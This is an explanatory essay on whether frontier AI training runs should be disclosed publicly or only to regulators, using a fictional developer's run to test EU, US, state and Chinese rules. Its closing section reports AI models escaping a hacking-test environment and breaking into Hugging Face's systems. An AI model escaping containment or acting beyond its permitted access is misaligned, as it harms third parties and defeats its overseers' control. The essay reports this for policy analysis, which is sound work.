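# Public versus regulator-only disclosure of frontier AI training runs

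## Training runs and what a notice of one would contain

A training run is the computation, lasting weeks or months, that produces an AI model from data. The largest runs produce frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable of their time. Very few companies can afford such a run. Governments, researchers and the companies disagree about whether a company should have to tell anyone before it starts one and, if so, whom.

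There are roughly four positions on disclosure. Under public notice, the company would publish a statement that the run will take place, with some facts about it. Under regulator-only notice, it would file the same statement with a government body that must keep it confidential. Divided notice would give the regulator all the facts and the public some of them, either immediately, later or in aggregate. The fourth position is to require no notice of individual runs. The dispute is about specific facts (dates, chip counts, addresses), and their importance depends on what happens in a run.

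### What happens in a training run

A model of this kind is a large collection of numbers, called weights. At the start of training the weights are close to random and the model is useless. In the first and usually longest stage, pre-training, a program feeds the model text and has it predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The program compares the prediction with the actual next token, then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early proposal for governing such models, remarks on how broad the resulting abilities are given how simple the exercise is.

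After pre-training, developers train the model further. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, the developer's software scores the attempts, and the training process adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers also do what they call alignment, which aims to make the model follow its users' intentions and refuse dangerous requests. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the flagship model it released in September 2026, credits the model to advances in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment.

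"The run" can mean pre-training alone or the whole sequence of training stages, and a rule about notice has to specify which. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model's life as beginning when the large pre-training run starts, though smaller experimental runs may come earlier. They count anything the same developer does to the model afterwards as work on the same model.

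A training run produces the model's finished weights, which are stored as files. Anyone who copies those files has the model without paying for the training.

The hardware consists of graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many simple calculations in parallel. At the briefing before Astra's launch, OpenAI's Aidan Clark said the company had pre-trained a model on more than 100,000 GPUs for the first time, at its Stargate data centre in Texas, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (吕 (2026), in *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战*). Meta trained its Muse Wonder models at a site in New Albany, Ohio. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes hundreds of thousands of GPUs there, spread over several buildings and working as a single machine, with about a million planned. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, reported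 that limits on power and cooling are pushing clusters of this size beyond single data centres.

A machine like that breaks down often. Lee and colleagues report an average of about 47,000 GPU-hours between interruptions in the Muse Wonder runs, which would mean a stoppage about every 28 minutes on 100,000 chips. Meta still kept its "goodput", roughly the share of time in which the job makes useful progress, above 85% in pre-training and above 90% in reinforcement learning. A developer can therefore plan an end date but should expect it to slip a little.

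Companies seldom publish what a single run costs. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks AI models and hardware, puts the price of an individual data centre in the tens of billions of dollars, though a data centre outlasts any one run. A run using 100,000 chips for 90 days would take 216 million chip-hours. At an assumed two dollars per chip-hour, the computation would cost about $430 million, excluding salaries, data and failed experiments.

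Prior notice of a training run depends on the developer being able to estimate the run's size before starting it. For a large pre-training run, the developer has to reserve the chips, decide how long to hold them, and choose a model size and a quantity of data to match. The European Commission concludes that the developer can estimate the run's size in advance because this planning comes first.

### Measuring the size of a run

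The usual unit of size is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. The European Commission gives a formula for estimating the total from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the duration in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U the share of that peak which the chips achieve in practice. Take 100,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second each, running for 90 days (7,776,000 seconds) at 40% utilisation:

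100,000 × 7,776,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

The example's chip speed is close to that of Nvidia's H100, for which the Commission uses a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second. Meta's Ohio site already has faster chips, so the example is somewhat modest for 2026.

The 40% is the least certain of the four numbers. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, and how much depends on the model and the engineers. The Commission assumes 50% in its examples. Meta (2026) reported only 20–25% with a large advertising model, after doubling its efficiency, although such models are harder to run efficiently than language models. The example comes to 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP at 20% and 3.9 × 10^26 at 50%. The Commission accepts any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%, which for the example means anything from about 2.2 to 4.0 × 10^26.

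The same total can also be estimated from the model's design. For many language models, training compute is about six times the number of weights multiplied by the number of training tokens. A run of 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP could train a model with one trillion weights on about 52 trillion tokens, or one with two trillion weights on about 26 trillion, so neither the model's size nor the amount of training data can be worked out from the total alone.

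Lawmakers use these totals to decide which models their rules cover. They set a compute threshold, a number of FLOP above which legal duties apply. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP; American legislators have tended to choose 10^26. The example run is about 31 times the first threshold and three times the second. It would pass 10^25 on its third day and 10^26 on its twenty-ninth. The run would exceed both thresholds despite the uncertainty about utilisation, but that uncertainty could easily determine whether a run planned at 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP crosses the American one.

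Toward the European threshold, the Commission counts the computation used in every stage that improves the model. This includes later training and the generation of private synthetic data (text that another model writes for training), even samples the developer discards. The Commission excludes safety testing and failed experiments. A developer that reported only its pre-training computation would understate the legal total.

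Compute is a stand-in for the dangerous abilities that concern lawmakers. Anderljung and colleagues defined frontier models by the dangerous abilities they could have, conceded that this definition was too imprecise for regulation, and suggested initially identifying the models by a very large amount of computation. Epoch AI calls training compute a useful proxy for capability because models trained with more of it tend to score higher on standard benchmark tests. Better data and algorithms weaken the link. But a developer can give a figure for compute before the model exists, which matters a great deal for prior notice.

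Outsiders mostly have to guess at the details of a training run. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the most capable systems are the least transparent, and that developers increasingly withhold training code, dataset sizes and the number of weights. To find models from lesser-known developers that were trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI has looked for benchmark scores that match those of models already known to be above that threshold, such as the original GPT-4, but this method works only after a model is released.

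### What a notice could contain

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to assess the risks of their frontier models, including before and during training where appropriate. They also promised to be open about how they did it, except where openness would increase risk or give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, asked what the companies could share before a run starts, so that governments and the public have time to prepare. The paper proposes eight kinds of information:

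1. **Dates:** when the company expects training to begin and end.
2. **Compute:** the expected total in FLOP.
3. **Data:** a description of the pre-training data, for example how far it includes biological sequences, and what the company has done to stop anyone planting harmful material in it.
4. **Expected capability:** how able the company expects the model to be, what risks it foresees, and whether the model will approach any of the danger thresholds in the company's safety policy.
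5. **Monitoring:** how the company will track abilities and risks during training, so that it continues only while the remaining risk stays acceptable.
6. **Location:** where the computing cluster is, who owns it, its main energy source and its total computing power.
7. **Security:** the physical, personnel and cybersecurity measures around the run.
8. **Evaluators:** which internal teams and outside bodies will test the model, with what resources and for how many weeks.

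Belfield argues that a notice would add little burden, since companies already have all the information it would contain before training. This is convincing for dates, compute and location, because a run couldn't happen without them. It is less certain for expected capability, because a company has a forecast only if it has done the forecasting its own commitments call for. Belfield also grants that training can produce surprises.

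Suppose a fictional company, Tarn AI, is planning the run in the worked example. Its notice might look like this.

| Field | Tarn AI's notice |
|---|---|
| Dates | Pre-training from 1 March to 29 May 2027; later training until the end of August |
| Compute | 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP for pre-training |
| Data | About 52 trillion tokens of web text, licensed books and journals, and computer code; no biological sequences; automated checks for planted material |
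| Expected capability | Better than Tarn's current model at software and research; may reach Tarn's danger threshold for cyberattacks; unlikely to reach the one for biological weapons |
| Monitoring | Tests on a saved copy of the model every two weeks; Tarn pauses the run if the copy crosses a danger threshold |
| Location | Tarn's own data centre in Nebraska; 100,000 chips with a combined peak of 10^20 FLOP per second; mainly gas power |
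| Security | Level 3 on the five-level scale of the research organisation RAND; weights stay on site; background checks for everyone with access |
| Evaluators | Tarn's safety team, a government institute and one non-profit group; six weeks of testing before release |

The entries overlap, which makes it hard to publish some and keep others secret. If Tarn struck out the compute line, a reader could still estimate the figure by multiplying the run's length by the cluster's peak speed and an assumed utilisation of 40%. A reader could also roughly estimate the number of weights from the data and compute lines. Belfield sees a use for the overlap. Dates, compute, data and expected capability should roughly fit one another, so a regulator could treat a mismatch as a reason to ask questions.

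### Who, when and how much

People who argue about "transparency" in AI often run together three choices that a lawmaker can make separately.

One choice is who receives the information. Tarn could send its notice to a ministry, post it on a website, or send the ministry one version and post another.

The timing of a notice can also vary. Tarn could report before training, during it (for example, if tests in week six show something unexpected), before release, or after an incident such as a theft of the weights. The timing limits what the notice can contain. In February 2027, Tarn has plans and forecasts but no finished model to test.

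Notices also differ in how much they disclose, which depends on the precision of each field as well as the number of fields. "More than 10^26 FLOP, in the first half of 2027, in the United States" is true of Tarn's run but contains far less information than the table.

A disclosure can combine any audience, timing and level of detail. A company might publish a long safety report on the day of release, or it might tell only a regulator, in confidence and the week before training, that a run will cross 10^26 FLOP. OpenAI's remarks about its Texas site and Meta's article about Ohio were public and included locations and chip numbers, which are among the more sensitive items on Belfield's list. But both companies chose which facts to disclose, and they did so after training the models in question, so neither case is an example of prior notice.

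### Who would read it

Four kinds of reader drive the dispute, and each would turn to a different part of Tarn's notice.

The public includes researchers, journalists, schools, employers and people who live near the data centre. Many of them would look first at the expected capability and the names of the evaluators. Competitors, the other companies training frontier models, would look at the dates and the compute for clues to when Tarn will release a model and what it is spending. A hostile state might use the same details to judge how fast another country is advancing, and see the location as a possible target for sabotage. Thieves who want the weights would care about where they are, how well Tarn guards them and when a set worth stealing will exist. Some thieves work for hostile states, but a criminal group with no interest in geopolitics could sell the weights or use them for fraud.

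Anything Tarn publishes for the first of these groups is also available to the other three. If Tarn instead files the information confidentially with the regulator, none of the four groups sees it as long as the regulator keeps it secret.

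## Who must be told about training runs now

No law in force in the European Union, the United States or China requires a company to tell the public that it is about to train a frontier model. Only the EU requires a company to tell a regulator, and its deadline can fall after training has started. The other laws require information later, typically when a company releases a model or something goes wrong with one.

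The United States had a broader duty under an executive order that lasted less than fifteen months. Since then, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models, and members of Congress have introduced a bill. China has run a filing system since 2022. We can use Tarn AI's fictional run, with 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP of pre-training from 1 March 2027, to test who would find out under each of these measures and when.

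### The American order of 2023

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It set reporting duties for companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models", meaning broad models that could seriously endanger national security, the economy or public health. The order set a provisional threshold of 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Companies above it had to keep the federal government informed about current and planned training, the security around it, who held the weights, and the results of red-team tests (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). Anyone with a very large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power.

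Biden's 2023 executive order compelled developers to notify the government before training, according to *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models*, a note on a later order by the law firm Crowell & Moring. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. In January 2024, companies were about to start reporting their safety tests under that law (Boak 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*).

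The government still lacked a regular procedure, and in September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export licensing at the Commerce Department, proposed one. A company would file a short notification every quarter if it was carrying out a training run of more than 10^26 operations, planned to start one within six months, or was acquiring a cluster with a peak above 10^20 operations per second. The bureau would then send questions about the training, its security, the weights and the tests, and the company would have 30 days to answer.

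Tarn would have had to report its March run by the middle of October 2026, about four and a half months ahead. Its cluster would not have counted, because the combined peak is exactly 10^20 operations per second and the rule covered only clusters above that. The government would have received much of the information Belfield proposes for a notice, but the public would have received nothing. The Defense Production Act bars officials from publishing confidential information collected under it unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defence. The bureau expected the rule to cover fifteen companies at most.

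President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the Commerce Department never finalized the rule. The proposed rule is probably the most detailed plan for regulator-only notice that any government has published. But the bureau got only as far as a pilot survey, so the plan offers little evidence on whether companies would have reported fully or officials would have kept the reports secret.

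### The European Union

Article 52 of the EU's AI Act requires a provider, the Act's term for a company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market, to notify the European Commission when the model reaches 10^25 FLOP or when "it becomes known" that it will. The provider must do this without delay and within two weeks at most. The Commission's *Article 52* page gives the text as of 27 July 2026, after the Digital Omnibus amendments, which did not change the article's wording.

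The deadline for notice depends on when a company "knows" its model will cross the threshold. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, providers should estimate the total compute before starting the large pre-training run and, if the estimate is above the threshold, notify within two weeks. If Tarn made its estimate in early December 2026, when it reserves the chips, it would owe a notice before the end of the year. If it finished the estimate on 28 February, the notice would be due on 14 March, when the run would be two weeks old and long past 10^25 FLOP. Europe therefore gets prior notice only if the company makes its estimate early. A company whose estimate is below the threshold has to keep tracking its compute for the whole life of the model, and must notify if the total later reaches the threshold.

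The guidelines describe how the Commission intends to enforce the Act, but they are not legally binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 52 means.

The European notice reliably covers only one of Belfield's eight kinds of information. Under the guidelines, it should give the estimated compute, to two significant figures, and explain how the company arrived at the estimate. If later training added a fifth to Tarn's pre-training compute, Tarn would report 3.7 × 10^26. It would not have to give the dates, the location, the data, the security measures or the evaluators' names.

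Some companies have a reason to send more information. A provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission strongly advises those who do to supply the number of weights, the amount of data, the training methods and other technical details, along with actual or forecast benchmark scores. The main way to succeed is to show that the model does not match the most advanced ones. A company training a true frontier model can hardly claim that, so these more detailed submissions will mostly concern weaker models.

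Besides giving notice, the provider of a frontier model has to assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission may learn a good deal about Tarn's model as this work goes on, but not from the notice itself.

Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission, and everyone else involved in applying the Act, to protect trade secrets, confidential business information and public and national security. Authorities may ask only for data they strictly need, and they must secure it and delete it once they no longer need it. The protection has exceptions, taken from EU trade secrets law, such as disclosure that exposes wrongdoing in the public interest.

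Article 52 requires the Commission to ensure that a list of models with systemic risk is made public and kept up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets and confidential business information. It is unclear whether the Commission has published one. Its page on this duty links to the guidelines but not to any list. Article 52 sets no deadline for the list and does not specify what an entry should contain, so a list of model names alone would probably satisfy it.

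Tarn's model could in principle appear on such a list while still in training. On the Commission's reading, a model falls into the systemic-risk class from the moment it meets the condition, which for Tarn would be the third day of the run. Tarn would surely object that the existence of an unannounced model is a trade secret. An entry before the first day of training would have no obvious legal basis, since there would be no model to classify.

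The Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026. A provider that fails to notify risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission can still classify the model if it learns of it from someone else. The duty falls only on companies that put a model on the EU market, and that gap is harder to close. Tarn is training in Nebraska, and in February 2027 it could say that it hasn't decided whether to sell in Europe. A model that Tarn kept for its own use in America might never come under the Act.

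### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its definition of a frontier developer, reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, covers anyone who has "trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations on it. Tarn would therefore come under the law when its run starts on 1 March, even before the total passes 10^26. However, the law does not require developers to report the start of a run.

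Kodama and Chen (2026) summarize the law's requirements in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a safety framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks and protect their model weights. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The law also requires a public report on each new frontier model by the day of its release.

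The closest thing to notice of a run is a summary that large developers send the Office of Emergency Services every three months, covering any assessment they have made of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. If Tarn's engineers started using the new model in June 2027, the state might learn of it that summer, after pre-training had finished but before the release. The public would not learn of it, because SB 53 exempts these summaries and the incident reports from California's public records law. The state must, however, publish anonymised totals of incidents each year, starting in 2027.

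California's SB 53 focuses on companies' practices and covers individual training runs only indirectly. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes it as a law meant to generate evidence about AI risks, which relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and gives government bodies the means to check. A state can get most of this evidence from companies' frameworks, test results and incident reports. It would need notice of training runs mainly if it wanted time to prepare, or wanted to know that a model existed before the developer disclosed it.

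New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, two months before Tarn's run. Kodama and Chen describe it as quite similar to California's law, except that developers have 72 hours to report an incident and must write more detailed frameworks. Illinois has followed with SB 315, which Ziosi also counts as inspired by California's law. Tarn could comply with all three laws and still begin its run without telling anyone.

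### The FRONTIER Act and other federal measures

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in July 2026 with sponsors from both parties. The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and a public registry that would list developers but has no field for training runs.

Registration would apply to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 operations and that, over the previous three years, had revenue of more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Such a company could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement would give the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact persons, and could cover any number of runs. Each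 company would renew its statement once a year, or sooner if its ownership or other details changed. The Under Secretary would publish a list of the companies that had filed, leaving out the contact details.

For an established developer, the list would reveal nothing about the timing of a run. A newcomer's first appearance would show that the company had at least begun a run above the threshold, but it would come late. Suppose the registry were already operating and Tarn first qualified on 1 March, the day its run began. The bill gives a new developer 90 days to file, so Tarn's statement would be due on 30 May, the day after pre-training ended. The penalty for failing to register would be $10,000 a day, or $900,000 over a 90-day run, which is about 0.2% of the $430 million the computation might cost.

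Developers would publish a fuller report on each new model by the day of release, with redactions to protect trade secrets and security. For a confidential release, such as one to a security agency, a company could send the report to the Under Secretary and postpone publication. Incident reports and quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use would be confidential, as in California. The very largest developers would also have to hire a licensed private verifier with access to unredacted records, who would report to the Under Secretary at least every six months. A verifier would probably know the details of Tarn's run, but the bill does not require verifiers to report that a run has started.

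Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development of a frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the sponsors. The Secretary could therefore stop a training run, but no one would have a routine duty to report that the run was under way. The bill relies on verifiers to raise the alarm within 72 hours of concluding that the danger is imminent. That may work for the largest developers, which must have a verifier, but a smaller company with a dangerous run would have no verifier to report it.

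The Under Secretary could raise the compute threshold but not lower it. If better algorithms made a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP as dangerous as today's largest runs, only Congress could bring it under the law. The European Commission has more freedom, since the AI Act lets it adjust its threshold as technology changes. The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on transparency about catastrophic risk. Trahan's office names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the target. A state probably couldn't require notice of training runs.

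The bill has moved slowly. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a page on a bill-tracking site, shows its referral to two House committees on 23 July and no later action. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August Representative Suhas Subramanyam, another sponsor, was pressing for a committee to amend and vote on the bill in September. He also wanted to add language on containing models after an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. But by 17 September, none of the eleven AI bills that committees had approved over the summer had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

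Federal agencies have not used other means to restore the duty to report training runs, at least in anything they have published. Executive Order 14409, which Trump issued in June 2026, set up a voluntary arrangement, but the framework for it was still unpublished in mid-October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). On 15 November the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips. The rule is meant to stop buyers from getting round export controls by renting computing power in third countries, and its announcement does not mention reports on training runs (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*). Campaigners are still asking for mandatory disclosure, and in late October the group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to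 develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

### China

China's filing duties depend on whether a service could influence public opinion, not on compute. Under rules in force since March 2022, a company whose recommendation algorithm could sway opinion or mobilise people must file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, within ten working days of launching the service. The company submits details of the algorithm, a security self-assessment and a text for publication. The regulator publishes the algorithm's name, the company, the product and the purpose, but not the assessment.

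A second set of rules, in force since August 2023, extends this to generative AI. A company that wants to offer the public a chatbot or similar service with the same potential influence must also pass a security assessment. In practice, it hands over a much larger file before launch, covering the sources of its training data, the results of tests on sensitive questions and the keywords it blocks. The regulator's public list, which had 302 entries at the end of 2024, gives only the model's name, the company, the province and the date.

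China pairs a public entry with a closed file, which is close to what supporters of divided notice want, and has shown that a regulator can run such a system for hundreds of models. But companies file only at launch. The 2023 rules exempt research and development that a company does not offer to the public, so a company like Tarn in China could train its model from March to August without filing anything, and would never have to file if it never launched the model. A small public chatbot trained with a thousandth of the compute would still need a full file.

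### The rules compared

Only the first three rows of the table concern notice of a run as such.

| Rule and status | Trigger | When information is due | Who receives it | What the public sees | What stays closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked January 2025) | More than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 on mainly biological data; very large clusters | Continuously, including for planned training | Federal government | Nothing | All reports |
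| Commerce Department proposal, September 2024 (never final) | Run above 10^26 operations, current or planned within six months; cluster above 10^20 operations per second | Every quarter, with 30 days to answer questions | Bureau of Industry and Security | Nothing | All reports |
| EU AI Act, Article 52 (in force) | 10^25 FLOP, reached or expected | Within two weeks of reaching the threshold or knowing that the model will | European Commission | A list of models, without trade secrets; unclear whether it exists yet | The compute estimate and method |
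| California SB 53 (in force) | Developer has begun or completed a run above 10^26 operations; stricter duties above $500 million in revenue | At release; within 15 days of an incident; quarterly for internal use | The public; Office of Emergency Services | Safety framework, report on each released model, yearly incident totals | Incident reports and internal-use summaries |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) and Illinois SB 315 | Broadly as in California | Broadly as in California; 72 hours for incidents in New York | The public; state authorities | Safety frameworks | Incident reports |
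| FRONTIER Act (bill, introduced July 2026) | Developer has begun or completed a run above 10^26 operations; registration depends on revenue and spending | Registration yearly; model report at release; incidents within 72 hours | The public; Under Secretary of Commerce | List of developers, safety framework, redacted model and audit reports | Incident reports, internal-use summaries, redacted passages |
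| China's algorithm and generative AI filing (in force) | Public service that could influence opinion | Ten working days after launch for algorithms; before launch for generative AI | Cyberspace Administration of China | Name, company and a few basic details | Security assessment, data sources, test results |

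## The case for telling the public

Under current laws, people outside government would probably first hear of Tarn's model when Tarn released it or chose to talk about it. Belfield gives the fullest argument for telling them before training, but would still keep security details for governments. For dates, compute and data, Belfield holds that the benefits of publication must be weighed against the drawbacks. Other writers have argued for publicity on different grounds, such as democratic rights and the danger of secret power. Some of these arguments support publishing a full notice, while others justify much less disclosure.

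### Time to prepare

Belfield argues that without notice, governments and the public learn about a powerful new model from a company's blog post. They then have to react in a hurry, and may overreact with badly aimed restrictions. If Tarn published its dates in February 2027, outside testers could keep staff free for September, and security teams could plan to fix weak systems before the release. Schools and job centres could start working out how a model that is better at software and research would affect coursework and retraining.

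American officials acted on early knowledge of a model in spring 2026. On 26 March, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was testing Claude Mythos, its most capable model so far. Anthropic had accidentally left a draft announcement in a publicly searchable data store. On 7 April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called in the heads of Wall Street banks to make sure they were protecting their systems against Mythos and similar models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026).

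Lead time is useful, but it is less clear that the public needs it. Bessent and Powell warned the bank chiefs in a private meeting, and they may have learned about Mythos from Anthropic rather than from the leak. A supporter of regulator-only notice could argue that preparation should work this way, with the government hearing first and warning those most at risk. But officials warn only the people they think of. Many of the bank chiefs were already in Washington for an industry meeting, and a school district or a small software company doesn't have that kind of access to officials.

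Belfield's list for the notice also lacks a release date and includes only the expected end of training. A school needs to know when pupils will have the model and what it will do. The expected-capability field would help with the second, if the forecast is accurate. The number of FLOP would be of little use to a school.

### Promises that outsiders can check

Tarn promises six weeks of testing by three groups of evaluators before release. Suppose its report on the finished model then describes two weeks of testing by Tarn's own staff. Critics wouldn't have to argue about how much testing is enough, because Tarn set the figure itself. (Medical researchers register drug trials in advance for a similar reason.)

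Belfield hopes such comparisons would also raise standards. If one company promised an uplift study, a controlled trial of how much a model helps people do something dangerous, its rivals might feel they had to match it. Belfield expects few commercial objections to publishing evaluators' names and schedules, since companies already include this information in their reports after training.

Publishing a forecast early also puts on record what a company knew. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which California's governor requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recount how researchers at ExxonMobil modelled future global warming with 63–83% accuracy while the company publicly treated such projections as speculative. Had the company published its own forecast at the outset, it would have found it much harder to treat them that way. Bommasani and colleagues conclude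 from this case, however, that outsiders should assess risks independently, which goes further than having companies publish forecasts.

The obvious weakness is that a company that expects the public to hold it to its forecast will write a vague one. Tarn says its model "may" reach one danger threshold and is "unlikely" to reach another, and almost no result would prove it wrong. Belfield answers that readers could compare a vague notice with a rival's precise one, but they can't if every company is vague. A rule requiring a probability for each threshold could partly fix this. Even then, one missed forecast would prove little, so forecasts would still be harder for the public to check than the number of weeks a company spent testing.

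### Consent

People can lower their own risk from tobacco by not smoking, and from car crashes by wearing a seat belt. Bommasani and colleagues point out that nobody can opt out in this way from AI's effects on society once companies have deployed it widely. If people can't avoid a risk, the argument goes, they have a claim to hear about it before someone takes it on their behalf. The argument applies to training because a model can do harm before its release, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026.

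But telling people about a training run doesn't get their consent, because a reader of Tarn's notice can't refuse the run the way a patient can refuse an operation after hearing its risks. Supporters reply that the consent is collective, and that voters and legislators can only permit or forbid what they know about. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, and Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, make a similar argument in the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). They write that all the frontier companies have said AI policy should come out of democratic deliberation, which is impossible if the public has no idea what the companies are building.

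This is a good reason to tell the public what kinds of systems exist and what they can do, but a weaker reason to publish notice of each run. Voters could have a well-informed debate about AI policy with yearly figures for the whole industry. They would need to know about Tarn's run in particular only if somebody, such as a court or a minister, could still stop it or attach conditions.

### A check on the regulator

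If Tarn filed its notice in confidence, warning that its model might cross the threshold for cyberattacks, and the regulator did nothing, no outsider would know to complain. If the notice were public, a journalist or a legislator could ask the regulator what it had done about the warning.

In California, companies' confidential incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services go on to legislators and the governor, possibly with trade secrets blacked out, CalMatters (2025) explained before the reporting law took effect. When OpenAI's models broke into another company in July 2026, the state's reporting system played no part. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the office, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Legislators could ask about this gap in the seven-month-old law because the companies involved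 had made the incident public.

For the public to act as a check on a regulator's inaction, people need to know only that there was something to decide. They are badly placed to judge the decision itself. Officials who have read Tarn's security plan may have sound reasons to leave the run alone, and public pressure could push them into an intervention that looks firm and achieves nothing. Tarn could therefore publish just its name, the threshold it expects to cross and the start date, and the other fields could stay closed.

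### Concentrated power

Kokotajlo and Ball worry that only a few people inside AI companies, and perhaps at the top of the American government, might know that a system with world-changing abilities exists. They call this imbalance of knowledge fundamentally inconsistent with a republican form of government. A company could abuse the secrecy by using an unannounced model to find weaknesses in rivals' systems, and a government could use one against its domestic opponents.

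Regulator-only notice does little to reduce this danger, because it informs only the government about what the developer is doing, and by mid-October the American government had not published even the framework for its voluntary arrangement.

Public notice of a training run is only a partial remedy. A developer could announce that it had trained a model and later give a security agency secret access to it. The notice would not reveal the deal or what the agency did with the model, but courts, reporters and legislators would know the model existed and could ask about it. A fuller remedy would require the developer to keep disclosing what the model can do and who is using it, long after the run had started.

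### Announcing capabilities instead of runs

Kokotajlo and Ball proposed that companies disclose major new capabilities rather than training runs. They wrote in October 2024, after California's governor had vetoed SB 1047, an earlier AI safety bill on which the two disagreed. When a frontier company first observes that a model has reached such a capability, by the measures in the company's own safety plan, the public would be told about the capability but not how the company achieved it. The government's AI Safety Institute could make the announcement without naming the company.

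They proposed three other measures alongside it. Companies would publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow. Companies would also publish their safety cases, the arguments for why a model won't cause a catastrophe, with sensitive passages removed. Employees who report dangers would have legal protection. Each measure could be a law or a voluntary promise.

For Tarn, this would differ greatly from prior notice. Tarn would publish nothing in February 2027, because it would have no model to observe. If a test in mid-April showed that a saved copy could carry out serious cyberattacks, the public would learn that an AI company had a model with this ability, but not necessarily which company, how large the run was or when it would end. People would get an observed fact instead of a forecast, and rivals would learn less about Tarn's plans. The proposal would also cover a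 model that Tarn never meant to release.

The drawback is that outsiders get no time to prepare before training begins. The scheme also relies on Tarn to set sensible thresholds and test for them promptly. Anonymity would make it less effective at holding companies to their promises, because critics can't check those promises without knowing which company made them.

OpenAI has since done something close to this with Astra, under its own name. On the evening of 6 August 2026, it concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability, the top level in its safety policy. It told the public the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), which defined the threshold and described the steps OpenAI was taking. The model's existence was already public because OpenAI had published mathematical proofs by Astra the previous Sunday, as SiliconANGLE's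 *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess ‘critical’ hacking capabilities* (2026) noted. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September and released the model later that month, so defenders had a few weeks' warning of a specific danger. Such a warning is much more useful to them than a FLOP count, though OpenAI was not required to give it.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, during an internal test of their hacking ability, OpenAI models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. An unreleased model did most of the damage, so the incident is a fair case for judging whether public knowledge of such models would help.

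On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems and that it had told the police. It didn't know which model was responsible, and guessed that it was a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or one whose weights anyone could download. OpenAI didn't know either. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate, and on 20 July it connected its own models to the attack.

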